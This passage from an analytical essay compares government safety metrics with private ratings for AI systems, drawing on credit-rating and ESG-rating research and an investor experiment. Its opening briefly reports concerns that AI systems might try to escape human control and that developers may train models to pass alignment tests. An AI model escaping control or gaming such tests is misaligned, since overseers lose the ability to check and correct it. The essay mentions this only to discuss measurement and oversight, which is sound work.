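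Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that developers may have trained their models to do well on the available alignment tests. Cotra also doubts that anyone can build safety standards on expert judgement whose evidence stays hidden. The measurement problem counts against an official metric too, since a government would have no better test to put into law. For now it probably favours private reviewers, who can at least explain their doubts, though buyers have to take much of the explanation on trust.

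A hospital would still get little practical help from METR, because the risk of an AI catastrophe has almost no bearing on whether System A invents drug doses. A defence ministry, though, might care a good deal about weak monitoring at its supplier. METR's reviews also depend on companies agreeing to take part. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did so for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents that developers use internally. Buyers considering any other developer would find nothing comparable in the report.

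### When the seller pays the rater

METR takes no fee from the companies it reviews, but many auditors and certifiers are paid by the companies they judge. Economists studied this arrangement closely after 2007, when mortgage securities with excellent credit ratings collapsed. Sellers may have picked the most favourable of several honest ratings, or the agencies may have inflated their ratings to win business.

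Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, show that honest raters are not enough. In their model each rater's estimate is right on average, but the seller can look at several ratings and publish only the best, and investors fail to allow for this. Suppose the raters' errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. The best rating then exceeds the truth, on average, by these amounts:

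| Ratings the seller obtains | Simple product (typical error of 2 points) | Complex product (typical error of 20 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 17 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 23 |

Sellers profit from shopping for ratings only if raters disagree enough. Suppose each additional rating costs the seller as much as it would gain from 5 more points. The seller of the simple product should then get one rating, and the seller of the complex product should get three. AI systems are complex and their raters use very different methods, so the right-hand column, for the complex product, is probably the better guide. Competition among raters makes the bias worse, because sellers have more ratings to choose from.

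A buyer who knew how many ratings the vendor had obtained could correct for this. If B's 80 was the best of three, the hospital should subtract 17 and treat it as a 63. The corrected figure would have a typical error of about 15 points, compared with 20 for a single rating. But the vendor has no reason to tell the hospital about the other two ratings.

In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro consider raters who may lie. The rater privately learns something about the product and proposes a rating, and the seller pays only if it decides to use that rating. A good rating for a bad product earns the fee, but the rater loses future business if the product later fails and exposes the lie. It therefore inflates the rating when:

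fee > chance of exposure × value of the business it would lose

If an AI auditor would earn $300,000 for a favourable certificate and lose $2 million of future profit if caught inflating the rating, a 10% chance of exposure makes the expected loss $200,000, so the auditor gains by inflating. At a 20% chance, the expected loss rises to $400,000 and the auditor does better to be honest. An AI auditor may often face the lower risk, because a hospital that finds a wrong summary can blame the doctor, the vendor's settings or the patient record before it blames the certificate. Bolton and colleagues also find that inflation is more likely in booms and when more buyers take ratings at face value.

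Under one proposal, sellers would pay the rater before learning the result, and the rater would disclose every rating it produces. The fee would then no longer depend on a good result, and sellers couldn't hide a bad one. A government could impose both rules on private raters without defining a safety metric itself. A rater might still be lenient in the hope of repeat business.

Funding varies a lot among AI safety raters. The Future of Life Institute relies on donors and publishes its AI Safety Index whether or not developers like their grades, so neither mechanism applies directly. But the institute has strong views about AI, and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Buyers' comparisons would be distorted if graders were harsher on companies whose policies they disliked, though not if they were equally harsh on every company.

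Developers generally pay for their own certification under ISO/IEC 42001, and they would also pay for the yearly audits that Illinois will require. Having to publish a summary makes an unfavorable audit harder to hide, but the developer still hires the auditor and can choose one known for leniency. The law therefore does more to prevent the concealment in Skreta and Veldkamp's model than the inflation that Bolton and colleagues describe. The external audits that six companies promised the White House carry a similar risk.

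Buyers could pay for the ratings instead. Credit rating agencies sold their ratings to investors until around 1970, when they switched to charging the companies that issue bonds. A common explanation is that photocopiers made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. A rater that sold reports on AI systems to hospitals would have the same problem, unless a large purchasing agency or a group of hospitals paid for the reports for everyone.

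### Credit ratings with and without legal force

Credit ratings are the hardest test for private raters, because the ratings failed very badly and investors kept using them. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Investors might have kept using ratings because they were still informative, but the law had also given investors little choice for decades.

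In 1936 US bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals judged speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to use ratings from agencies it recognised to decide how much capital brokers must hold. Later rules for money market funds and insurers used ratings too. Without a good rating, some buyers therefore could not hold a bond, and others needed more capital to hold it. The law professor Frank Partnoy argues that the agencies were largely selling "regulatory licenses", which would keep their value even if the ratings contained little information.

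One agency's change in status helps to separate the two effects. The Canadian agency DBRS already rated many US companies when the SEC recognised it in February 2003. Its ratings contained the same information as before, but they now counted under the rules. Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, found that bond yields then moved in the direction of the DBRS ratings. If DBRS rated a company one notch higher than the other agencies, the company's borrowing cost fell by 0.39 percentage points, or $390,000 a year on $100 million of debt. The effect was larger near the boundary of investment grade, where many of the rules applied. Recognition might also have improved DBRS's reputation, but that wouldn't easily explain why the effect was larger near the boundary.

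Evidence also suggests that investors use ratings for information. In April 1982 Moody's divided its broad rating classes into finer ones, without any change in the companies. Regulations generally relied on the broader classes, so the finer grades had little legal importance. Even so, Kliger and Sarig (2000), in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, found that bonds rose in value when the new grade was better than investors had expected and fell when it was worse.

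After the financial crisis, lawmakers tried to end regulators' reliance on credit ratings through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required federal agencies to replace ratings in their rules with other standards of creditworthiness. State insurance regulators had already begun doing this at the end of 2009, when they replaced ratings with loss estimates from the investment firm PIMCO to set capital requirements for mortgage securities. A year later, they added estimates from BlackRock for commercial mortgages. Private firms still made the judgements, but regulators chose the firms, so sellers of the securities could no longer shop for a lenient one.

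*Regulatory Forbearance in the US Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2022) found that, after the change, insurers were much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets, which were still subject to the old rules. The difference was greater among insurers that were short of capital. This suggests that insurers had been selling downgraded securities partly because the rules made them expensive to hold. But the reform also sharply reduced the capital that insurers needed for mortgage securities, so the result doesn't show what would happen if regulators replaced ratings with an equally strict measure.

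These studies show that both law and information mattered, but not how much each contributed. Kisgen and Strahan measured what legal status added to one agency's ratings, and Kliger and Sarig measured a reaction to new information. Neither measured the total influence of ratings. S&P, Moody's and Fitch have remained dominant since 2010, but that doesn't show how much each factor contributed either, because many investment funds write ratings into their own policies and state insurance regulators still use them for most corporate bonds.

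Private AI ratings still have little legal force, so they have to win buyers on their merits or because large customers demand them. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills could change that by relying on independent verifiers. A developer would then need a verifier's approval for legal reasons, and verifiers could keep their clients even if hospitals learned nothing from their work. Like credit ratings, private judgements would have gained the upper hand partly because the law relied on them.

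### What supervision could fix

The EU has chosen to supervise environmental, social and governance (ESG) raters rather than replace them. Its ESG Ratings Regulation (2024/3005) has applied since July 2026. Raters based in the EU need authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), and foreign raters need one of several forms of approval. Raters must explain their methods and data sources, and make clear whether a rating concerns financial risks to the company or the company's effect on the world. If they combine the three scores into one, they must disclose the weight of each. The regulation also restricts raters from doing other business that could create conflicts of interest, such as consulting for the companies they rate. ESMA can fine raters that break the rules up to 10% of their annual turnover.

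The regulation doesn't tell raters what to conclude or make them all use one method. This is close to Berg and colleagues' recommendation to standardise the data that companies disclose, make raters' methods transparent, and let raters compete on interpretation. Buyers would then still see disagreement, but more of it would be about opinions and less about facts.

Similar rules for AI raters would help the hospital most when two scores conflict. If the auditor had to publish its weights, the hospital could see that A's 50 came mostly from poor accuracy, which is the hospital's main concern. Limits on consulting would also make the auditor less likely to give B an 80 to win other work from its vendor.

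This kind of supervision does less to stop companies from shopping for favourable ratings. The EU regulation lets companies pay for their own ratings, and it exempts ratings that a client orders for private use and doesn't intend to publish. A company can therefore get several private opinions, then commission a public rating from the most favourable rater. To prevent this, a regulator would have to require disclosure of every rating a company obtained, as Bolton and colleagues suggest, or let someone other than the company choose the rater.

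Buyers may also trust supervised raters too much. ESMA authorises a rater and checks how it works, but does not confirm that any particular rating is right. The SEC's recognition of credit agencies was similarly limited and did not prevent the mistaken triple-A ratings of 2006. A hospital that saw "authorised by the regulator" on an auditor's certificate might reasonably trust the auditor's honesty more, but it would have no new evidence that the auditor can tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

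## The case that neither would decide many purchases

The two cases so far assume that buyers give safety scores real weight. A sceptic would reply that most organisations choose AI systems on performance, price and convenience, and that a safety score changes few purchases unless a rule makes it binding. Investors in the green revenue experiment likewise had financial performance to consider alongside the two green measures.

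Suppose the hospital's tender gives 60% of the marks for performance, 30% for price and 10% for safety. If the hospital takes its safety mark from the official test alone, System A's 30-point lead is worth 3 marks. If it uses only the auditor's score, System B gains 3 marks instead. The choice of measure therefore changes the winner only if the systems are within 3 marks of each other on performance and price combined. If B costs the same as A and scores 6 points higher for summarising records, it leads by 3.6 marks before safety is counted and wins under either measure.

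Buyers may give safety little weight because they don't care about it, or because they don't know about the scores, can't interpret them, or don't believe them. A better metric couldn't make indifferent buyers care, but it might help with the other problems. Evidence from investors gives some idea of which problem is more common.

### Green investors who ignore the ratings

*Do Retail Investors Care About ESG Ratings?* (Janssen and Zhang, 2025) surveyed 2,025 Germans who invest in shares or funds. About 45% had never heard of ESG ratings, and another 31% had heard of them but weren't sure what they meant. Only 6% used them when investing. 68% said they owned sustainable equity funds, but only about 9% of these owners used the ratings.

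People who felt good about investing sustainably, or who believed it helped the environment and society, were more likely to own sustainable funds. Only 29% of the owners surveyed, and 11% of non-owners, agreed that private agencies' sustainability ratings were credible.

This supports the sceptic's view of ratings, but it doesn't show that people are indifferent to what the ratings measure. Many of these investors wanted something sustainable and relied on the fund's description of itself. A hospital could likewise rely on a vendor's claim that its product is safe. But hospitals have purchasing staff whose job includes reading such documents, so 6% is probably too low a guess for them.

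### Disagreement drives buyers away

Janssen and Zhang then showed the same people ratings from two private agencies, MSCI and LSEG. Each participant made nine hypothetical choices, dividing €1,000 between a conventional fund and a sustainable one. The agencies rated both funds by percentile, so a 75 meant a better rating than 75% of funds. Both agencies always rated the conventional fund 50, while each rated the sustainable fund 25, 50 or 75.

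Each extra percentile in the sustainable fund's average rating added about €8 to the amount invested in it, and each extra percentile of disagreement between the agencies removed about €1.1. These figures assume that a bad rating costs as much as a good one adds. A second version of the analysis drops that assumption, and its estimates imply the following changes:

| MSCI rating | LSEG rating | Investment compared with two ratings of 50 |
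|---|---|---|
| 75 | 75 | +€143 |
| 75 | 25 | −€89 |
| 25 | 75 | −€103 |
| 25 | 25 | −€252 |

The agencies disagree in the two middle rows. Participants trusted MSCI slightly more, so a fund with MSCI's support received about €13 more than a fund with LSEG's. But both funds received less than a fund that both agencies rated 50, by about €96 on average. Disagreement itself accounts for about €41 of this gap. The rest is because a bad rating lowered the amount a fund received by more than a good rating raised it.

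So when the raters disagreed, people mostly withdrew from the product, and their preference between raters made little difference. Janssen and Zhang explain this with a model in which disagreement makes investors less certain of a fund's true sustainability, which they dislike. If hospitals reacted in the same proportion, using the simpler estimates of €8 and €1.1, a 30-point gap between two scores would reduce a system's appeal as much as a drop of about 4 points in its average. Systems A and B both average 65, so a third system that scored 61 on both tests would do about as well as either.

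A seller with conflicting ratings therefore gains most by improving the worse one, whoever issued it. In the simpler analysis, a one-percentile improvement in the lower rating was worth about €5, compared with €3 for the higher one.

The effect of disagreement was nearly three times smaller among investors with the largest share of their equity in sustainable funds than among those with none. More financially literate investors reacted more strongly. It is hard to say which group hospitals would resemble, since a purchasing department may be both expert at reading scores and already committed to buying something.

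The experiment probably exaggerates the influence of ratings, because the funds differed in little else and no real money was at stake. But both raters were private. If buyers trusted a government much more than a private auditor, the €13 preference for one source could be much larger.

### An official label with almost no effect

The EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR) allows a test with an official measure. Since March 2021, fund managers have had to place each fund they sell in the EU in one of three categories, named after articles of the regulation. Article 9 funds have a sustainable investment objective, Article 8 funds promote environmental or social characteristics, and Article 6 covers the rest. As with green revenue, the government defines the measure and the seller applies it to itself, though the SFDR's definitions are much looser.

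Allcott, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Regulating Greenwashing*, followed 13,582 funds for nine months before and after the rules took effect. They compared flows (the money investors put in minus what they took out) across the three categories. Relative to Article 6 funds, monthly flows rose by 0.04% of assets for Article 8 funds and fell by 0.06% for Article 9 funds. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero.

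Allcott and colleagues also found no effect on investor flows when funds were downgraded or upgraded. In late 2022, before stricter requirements took effect, managers moved funds worth several hundred billion euros from Article 9 down to Article 8.

The funds' holdings changed little. Emissions relative to revenue fell by about 8% in Article 8 portfolios after the rules were announced and introduced, but the decline seems to have begun before the announcement. Article 9 portfolios showed no such fall, though they improved slightly on two other environmental measures.

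The funds that became Article 9 were already attracting more money than the others before the label existed, so indifference doesn't explain these results well. Investors could identify many of these funds without the label, since about 86% already had an explicit sustainability mandate, compared with 0.3% of Article 6 funds.

The label was also hard to understand. Allcott and colleagues surveyed 1,465 investors in eleven European countries, and fewer than a quarter had heard of the SFDR. Of those who had, only 42% knew that Article 9 was the greenest category. By comparison, 68% of those who knew the "globes" of Morningstar, a private investment research firm, could identify five globes as its top sustainability rating.

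In an experiment, the same investors each divided €1,000 among four funds, then did so again with a different set of funds and added sustainability information. Two participants, chosen at random, would have one of their choices carried out with real money. Some investors saw the official category as the industry usually presents it. Others saw a version the researchers designed, with less text, plain definitions and a colour for each category.

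| Information added | Change in the share invested in Article 8 or 9 funds |
|---|---|
| Official category, usual format | −0.7 percentage points (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Morningstar globes | +6.6 percentage points |
| Official category, plain format | +11.4 percentage points |

The usual official label did worse than the private rating, while the plain official label did at least as well as the private one. Both official labels used the same three categories, so the difference came from presentation. If a government publishes an AI safety score in an obscure format, buyers could ignore it, and the government could wrongly conclude that they don't care about safety.

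In the experiment, however, a fund's Article classification and its globe rating never disagreed. Article 9 funds always had five globes, Article 8 funds four and Article 6 funds three, so participants never had to decide which source to believe.

*The importance of labels for sustainable investments* (Ferriani, 2024) compared how Morningstar ratings and the official categories influenced fund flows. Investors put more money into funds with better Morningstar ratings, while the official categories generally didn't explain differences in flows, except for Article 9 funds. This is some evidence that buyers would follow private ratings, but many investors couldn't understand the official label in this comparison.

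### A private rating that moved billions

Morningstar introduced its globes in March 2016, when it rated more than 20,000 funds with over $8 trillion in assets. The best 10% of funds received five globes and the worst 10% received one. The ratings were unsolicited, so funds couldn't hide a bad one.

Hartzmark and Sussman (2019), in *Do Investors Value Sustainability?*, found that US funds had attracted similar flows before they received different globe ratings. Over the 11 months after the ratings appeared, five-globe funds had inflows of about 4% of their size, and one-globe funds had outflows of about 6%. They estimate that the ratings brought at least $24 billion into five-globe funds and drove at least $12 billion out of one-globe funds.

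Noisy data alone does not explain this difference from the SFDR result. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is a gain of about 3% over 11 months for Article 9 funds and less than 2% for Article 8 funds. An effect as large as the one for five-globe funds is therefore unlikely in either category.

Investors responded to the number of globes Morningstar gave each fund, but the score and percentile it also published had little effect of their own. Flows did not differ significantly among funds with two, three or four globes.

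Hartzmark and Sussman also ran an experiment in which business students and online participants expected five-globe funds to earn more and carry less risk. The real five-globe funds showed no sign of higher returns in the 11 months of data. Some of the money may therefore have come from people who thought sustainability would cost them nothing. However, participants who considered environmental or social factors favoured these funds by more than their financial expectations could explain.

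*Sustainability or performance?* (Gantchev, Giannetti and Li, 2024) found that fund managers bought sustainable stocks to improve their globe ratings and attract money, but those purchases underperformed. Once investors could see that sustainability conflicted with performance, the ratings stopped affecting fund flows, and managers stopped trading to improve them.

This is probably the sceptic's best evidence. Buyers may favour products with high safety scores while they believe the safer product is also the better one, then lose interest when they learn it isn't. A model that refuses more requests, or needs a human to approve each step, could lose customers after a few months of use even if its high score helped to sell it.

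### Disclosure that made sellers' claims believable

Kohl (2026), in *The Role of ESG Narratives and Mandatory ESG Fund Disclosure*, reaches a more favourable view of the SFDR by asking a narrower question. Kohl looked only at funds with a sustainability theme and used 450,000 old factsheets to see how managers described these funds. Some funds presented sustainability purely as a way to earn higher returns. Others, which Kohl calls impact-focused, also stated an environmental or social goal.

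Before the SFDR, impact-focused funds attracted less money than funds that promised only returns. Among funds of similar size, they ranked 7 to 11 percentiles lower by flows. After the rules arrived, the gap essentially disappeared. Managers also became more likely to adopt an impact focus, especially for the versions of their funds that the rules covered.

Kohl's findings and those of Allcott and colleagues can both be right. The official categories may have done little to draw money into green funds as a whole while changing which green funds people chose. But managers chose how to describe their own funds, so something else about the funds whose descriptions changed could have attracted the money.

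Kohl therefore ran a field experiment with 257 German investors, recruited through a shareholders' association and a financial magazine. They chose between a conventional fund and each of two sustainable funds, and stated the highest extra annual fee they would pay on a €1,000 investment to get the fund they preferred. Five participants would receive a real investment based on their choices.

In one group, the first sustainable fund promised to beat the market through sustainability, and the second stated an impact goal with a moderate return. Compared with participants who saw no such statements, this group was 20 percentage points less likely to choose the impact-focused fund over the conventional fund, and the fee they would pay for it was €2.94 lower. They expected lower returns from it but didn't expect it to do more good.

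When Kohl added the official SFDR labels, participants expected the impact-focused fund to do more good. They would pay €1.16 more for it, which recovered about two fifths of the loss, and the share choosing it rose by 5.5 percentage points. The labels had no detectable effect on participants who saw no statements of motive, or on those who saw two impact-focused funds. Kohl takes this as a sign that the labels worked by making a claim credible, rather than because their colours caught people's eyes.

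The experiment is too small to settle this. Only 73 people were in the group where the label worked, so a rise of 5.5 points is a net change of four people. The differences between that group and the others could be due to chance. Kohl also excluded people who didn't regard climate change as a serious problem, so the remaining investors were probably keener on sustainable funds than most.

The mechanism is still plausible. Participants most often named mistrust of funds' claims when asked what kept them from investing more sustainably. A mandated AI metric could work this way even if few buyers compared the scores. If System A's vendor says its product rarely invents drug doses, the hospital may believe the claim more readily when an official result supports it and a regulator can punish false statements.

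### Simplicity, novelty and enforcement

Of the factors that might lead buyers to follow a rating, simplicity has the best evidence. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, an official label had no measurable effect in its original format but a strong effect in a plainer one. Buyers comparing an official score with a private rating may follow whichever is easier to understand, regardless of who issued it.

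But a simple label discards information. If the government sorted AI systems into five bands and buyers noticed only the top and bottom ones, a developer in the second band would have no advantage over one in the fourth. A's 80 and B's 50 could both fall in the middle bands, and the official test would then give the hospital no reason to prefer A.

Whether the ratings gave investors new information is harder to judge, because Morningstar's globes also repackaged public information. Before 2016, however, investors could not easily tell how sustainable an ordinary fund was if it made no claims on the subject, whereas most of the funds that became Article 9 had already advertised their purpose. Similarly, a hospital would learn more from a mandated AI score for a small vendor's medical software than from one for a famous model that outsiders have tested many times.

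The evidence on enforcement is weaker. EU authorities tightened the SFDR's requirements in 2022, around the time of several prominent greenwashing cases, and Kohl cannot separate the effect of this pressure from that of the disclosure rules. Investors didn't react to downgrades even during the stricter period. When explaining their choices, some of Kohl's participants still doubted the official categories because of earlier enforcement problems.

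*ESG Disclosure and Green Investment in the EU* (Levels, 2026) reviewed 99 studies for the Dutch central bank and found that companies with better sustainability disclosure or performance generally had easier access to finance and better terms. Levels describes the evidence as fragmented, and much of it concerns associations that may have other causes. Even so, the evidence makes it hard to defend the claim that such information never matters.

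None of these labels barred investors from buying a fund. A required minimum score depends much less on the buyer's interest, because a purchasing officer has to check it whether or not anyone at the hospital cares about it. If the tender required at least 60 on the official test, B's better performance could no longer win it the contract.

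## The investor experiment that set the two measures against each other

Nipper and colleagues asked people to judge companies whose official measure, green revenue, disagreed with their private sustainability rating, which none of the fund experiments did. When one measure was good and the other bad, people were equally willing to invest whichever measure was the good one. Green revenue had more influence only when a company could avoid showing a poor rating. In their 2022 preprint, Nipper and colleagues concluded that green revenue has more influence when the two disagree, which is a broader claim than their results suggest.

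### What the participants saw

Nipper and colleagues recruited 180 US residents through CloudResearch, an online platform for paid survey work. Each earned $3.50 for a task that took under 12 minutes on average. Participants played the role of a private investor and judged 18 aluminium companies, one at a time and in random order. For each company, they used a slider from 0% to 100% to show how likely they would be to invest.

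The only information participants had about a company was its financial performance, green revenue and sustainability rating. Each was high (above the industry average) or low (below it), and green revenue and the sustainability rating could also be "not reported". Every participant saw all 18 combinations (2 × 3 × 3).

The instructions described green revenue much as the EU Taxonomy defines it, but didn't mention the EU or any real rating agency. The rating came from an independent non-profit called the Sustainability Agency. Companies that wanted a rating filled in its questionnaires. The agency then judged the amount and quality of the environmental information they disclosed, and what managers were doing about the company's environmental impact.

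Participants answered two multiple-choice questions that tested whether they understood who produced each measure. Only 99 people got both right, and Nipper and colleagues left the other 81 out of the analysis. Those who failed had spent only about eight minutes on the survey, so many had probably skimmed the instructions. Real investors also skim, and the results may not apply to people who don't know where a score comes from.

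The experiment avoids a problem that Levels finds in much of the research on sustainability reporting. When reporting is voluntary, companies with better records are more likely to report, so it is hard to tell whether investors are responding to the report or the record. In this experiment, the researchers decided which result each company got.

### A lead of 4.5 points

This table gives the average stated chance of investing in each kind of company, across both levels of financial performance:

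| | Low green revenue | Green revenue not reported | High green revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low rating | 27.4% | 30.8% | 45.6% |
| Rating not reported | 31.2% | 31.7% | 50.2% |
| High rating | 45.7% | 49.3% | 63.9% |

The preprint's main conclusion comes from two of these nine figures. A company with high green revenue and no rating scored 50.2%, while one with low green revenue and a high rating scored 45.7%. The 4.5-point gap is too large to attribute to chance.

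Nipper and colleagues chose this pair because companies can withhold a poor rating but must disclose low green revenue. Compared with those baselines, high green revenue raised the chance of investing by an average of 18.7 percentage points, and a high rating raised it by 14.1. The difference is necessarily the same 4.5 points.

Even on this comparison, a good rating made up for much of the loss from low green revenue. A company with low green revenue and no rating scored 31.2%. A high rating added 14.5 points, about three quarters of the 19 points it would have gained by making its revenue green. If AI buyers behaved in the same way, a developer with a poor official score could make up most of the loss with a good private rating, which might cost far less than making its model safer.

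### A tie in the real conflict cases

In the preprint's main comparison, only one of the two companies has measures that disagree. The other has good green revenue and no rating. To see which measure investors follow when the two disagree, we need to compare a company that has good green revenue and a bad rating with one that has bad green revenue and a good rating. Nipper and colleagues included low ratings only for completeness and didn't test this pair, but their table includes both figures. The company with good green revenue scored 45.6%, and the company with the good rating scored 45.7%.

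If this comparison's margin of error is similar to the main one's, about 2.4 points either way, one measure could still have a small advantage, but an advantage of 4.5 points is very unlikely.

The two measures also had almost the same average effect. Raising green revenue from low to high increased the chance of investing by 18.2 points when the company's rating was low, and raising the rating from low to high increased it by 18.3 points when green revenue was low. Green revenue therefore did not outweigh the rating in either of the first two senses, on average or when the two conflicted.

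The 4.5-point lead came from the difference between a bad rating and a missing one. With high green revenue, a company scored 45.6% if it showed a low rating and 50.2% if it showed none. So the winner depends on what companies have to publish. Take one company with good green revenue and a bad rating, and another with the reverse, and suppose that each leaves out its bad result whenever it can:

| Results that companies cannot leave out | Company with good green revenue | Company with good rating | Lead |
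|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 45.6% | 45.7% | None |
| Green revenue only | 50.2% | 45.7% | Green revenue, by 4.5 points |
| Rating only | 45.6% | 49.3% | Rating, by 3.7 points |
| Neither | 50.2% | 49.3% | Green revenue, by 0.9 points |

The second row corresponds to a mandated metric alongside solicited ratings. AI is now closer to the third row, because developers can decline official testing but cannot stop the Future of Life Institute from grading them.

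Suppose hospitals reacted like these participants, and the auditor published its ratings whether vendors liked them or not. While the official test was voluntary, System B's vendor would leave out its score of 50, and B would lead A by 3.7 points. A law that made both vendors publish their official scores would remove B's lead without putting A ahead. A would pull ahead only if its vendor could also hide the auditor's rating of 50.

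We can't infer from these figures how many hospitals would choose each system, because participants judged companies separately and never had to pick one over another. A tie on average could mean that most participants had no preference, or that half followed the metric and half followed the rating.

Nipper and colleagues expected contradictory results to unsettle investors, but the table shows no sign of this. The two conflict cases average 45.6%, almost exactly halfway between the figures for the company with two good results and the company with two bad ones. The German investors who withdrew money when two agencies disagreed may have reacted differently because both agencies claimed to rate the same thing.

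### What a missing rating meant

The instructions said that participants could not infer from a missing result that a company was hiding something. Getting a rating was voluntary, and some companies weren't covered by the green revenue law. The 4.5-point lead depends on participants judging a missing rating less harshly than a bad one. If they had assumed that a missing rating meant a bad one, as the theory of unravelling predicts, the company with high green revenue and no rating would have scored 45.6%, and there would have been no lead.

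It also weakens the experiment as evidence that investors are naturally lenient about silence. The researchers had told them to be.

Participants were less lenient than the instructions implied. Someone who thought an unrated company was equally likely to be above or below average should have placed it halfway between companies with high and low ratings. With high green revenue, that would be about 55%, but participants gave it 50%. They gave a company that reported neither measure 31.7%, almost the same as an unrated company that reported low green revenue. They may have been suspicious, or they may just have given credit for good results they could see.

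The non-profit in this experiment published its ratings online, so a company that reported no rating had probably never asked for one. A hospital might treat a missing certificate more harshly, since the vendor could have hidden a poor audit.

### Who defined the measure and who applied it

To pass the attention check, participants had to know that companies calculated their own green revenue and that an independent agency determined the rating. The agency also looked more trustworthy than many AI certifiers because the instructions included nothing about fees.

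The tie may therefore reflect two effects that cancelled out. Participants could have trusted a government definition more than a private one, but an outside judge more than a company's own calculation. An official AI test run by government evaluators would have both advantages, so it might do better than green revenue did. The rating relied on companies' answers to questionnaires and rewarded them partly for disclosing a lot, so an auditor that had tested the product itself might also do better than the rating did.

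The experiment with aluminium companies changed three things at the same time: who defined the measure, who applied it and who had to publish it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary them one at a time. They could show two groups of hospital buyers the same safety score, and tell one group that it came from the government and the other that it came from an auditor.

### Counting good results

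Compared with no rating, a high rating added 13.8 points when a company's green revenue was high and 14.5 when it was low, a difference that could easily be chance. Nipper and colleagues had thought a high rating might add less when green revenue was already high, because clean operations should improve both measures and the rating would then mostly repeat what investors already knew.

They explain this with a "counting heuristic", a mental shortcut in which people count good and bad signs without considering how informative each one is. The idea comes from *Firms with Inconsistently Signed Earnings Surprises* (Koonce and Lipe, 2017), a study of how potential investors judge companies that sometimes beat earnings expectations and sometimes miss them. In several experiments, investors' judgements depended on both how many times a company had beaten or missed expectations and by how much.

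All nine results in the aluminium experiment roughly fit this explanation. Companies with no good result scored between 27% and 32%, those with one scored between 46% and 50%, and the company with two scored 64%. It made little difference which measure the good result came from.

However, participants could do little except count the good results, because they saw only "high" or "low" and couldn't tell a company just above the industry average from one far above it. A hospital that sees a 95 from one source and a 45 from the other has more information. The margin of error is also wide enough that participants may have discounted the second good result by about 4 points, which would be more than a quarter of the rating's effect.

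Rewarding a company for both results may also have been more sensible than Nipper and colleagues suggest. In a study with Maurice Dumrose and Julia Eckert, Rink (2025), in *Sustainable Finance*, compared four agencies' environmental ratings with a data provider's estimates of how much of each company's eligible revenue met the EU Taxonomy's climate criteria. The correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.19, so each measure explained less than 4% of the variation in the other. The ratings clearly do not just repeat the green revenue estimates, though low correlations could also mean that one of the measures is mostly noise.

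The link was closer for companies that earned all their revenue from activities on the EU's list. Among these, a company whose revenue all met the criteria had an MSCI rating about 24 points higher, on a scale of 100, than a similar company with no qualifying revenue. For other companies the difference was 8 points. Aluminium production is on the list, so investors might learn less from a second good result for an aluminium producer than for most companies. Even with a 24-point difference, though, many companies could have high green revenue and poor ratings.

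### Attitudes to government, and the influence of profits

After the 18 judgements, participants answered questions about their attitudes to government regulation and the environment. Nipper and colleagues split them into two groups at the midpoint for each attitude. The table below shows how much more green revenue influenced each group's judgements than the rating did, first in the preprint's main comparison and then in the real conflict cases. The conflict figures are calculated from the preprint's regression estimates. A negative number means that the rating had more influence.

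| Group or condition | Lead when the bad rating is missing | Lead when the bad rating is visible |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 4.5 | −0.1 |
| More favourable to government regulation | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| Less favourable to government regulation | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Stronger environmental attitude | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Weaker environmental attitude | 1.7 | −0.9 |
| High financial performance | 6.8 | −0.5 |
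| Low financial performance | 2.2 | 0.3 |

People who favoured regulation responded more strongly to green revenue than the others did, by 6.6 points, but responded about the same to the rating. This is the experiment's best evidence that a measure's official origin matters in itself. It seems to matter only to some people, and it could lead those who distrust regulation to give the metric less weight.

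The overall tie may therefore combine people who lean slightly towards the metric with people who lean slightly towards the rating. The two groups differ by 4 points in the conflict cases, but similar comparisons between groups have a margin of error of nearly 5 points, so the gap could be due to chance. People with different views of regulation may also differ in other ways that affect how they invest. Still, a hospital could plausibly choose which score to follow based on how much it trusts the government that designed the test.

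Financial performance had a much larger effect than either green measure. Across the four kinds of company that the preprint concentrates on, the average chance of investing was 73% when financial performance was high and 23% when it was low. The chance was 36% for a company with poor finances but high green revenue and a high rating, and 49% for one with good finances but poor results on both green measures. This clearly supports the sceptic's view that buyers care more about performance, although both green measures also mattered.

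High green revenue raised the chance of investing by 23 percentage points for companies with good finances and by 14 for those with poor finances. Nipper and colleagues suggest that investors pay more attention to sustainability once a company's finances have caught their interest. But the difference depends partly on whether we measure the increase in percentage points or relative to the starting chance. Among companies with no rating, high green revenue raised the chance from 53% to 76% when finances were good, and more than doubled it, from 9% to 24%, when they were poor.

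As with the German fund experiment, the effects of both green measures are probably smaller in real decisions than in this experiment, because participants knew little else about each company.

### From the preprint to the journal version

Nipper and colleagues published the journal version of their preprint in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Environmental Management*, online in 2024 and in a 2025 issue. They had written in the preprint's abstract that green revenue affects investment more than the rating "if the two metrics disagree", but they left this claim out of the journal abstract. There they emphasise that ratings have an additional effect whether green revenue is low or high, and so remain relevant to companies and investors.

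This is a change of emphasis, since the preprint also describes green revenue as complementing ratings rather than replacing them. The abstract doesn't explain the change, but the new emphasis fits the preprint's results better. At either level of green revenue, a high rating adds about 14 points compared with no rating and 18 compared with a low one.

The journal abstract gives no sample size or effect sizes, so readers can't tell from it whether the published results come from the same 99 people or whether the numbers changed. Anyone who cites the study as proof that an official metric outweighs a private rating when the two disagree is relying on the preprint and on a comparison in which one company had no rating.

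### From online participants to professional buyers

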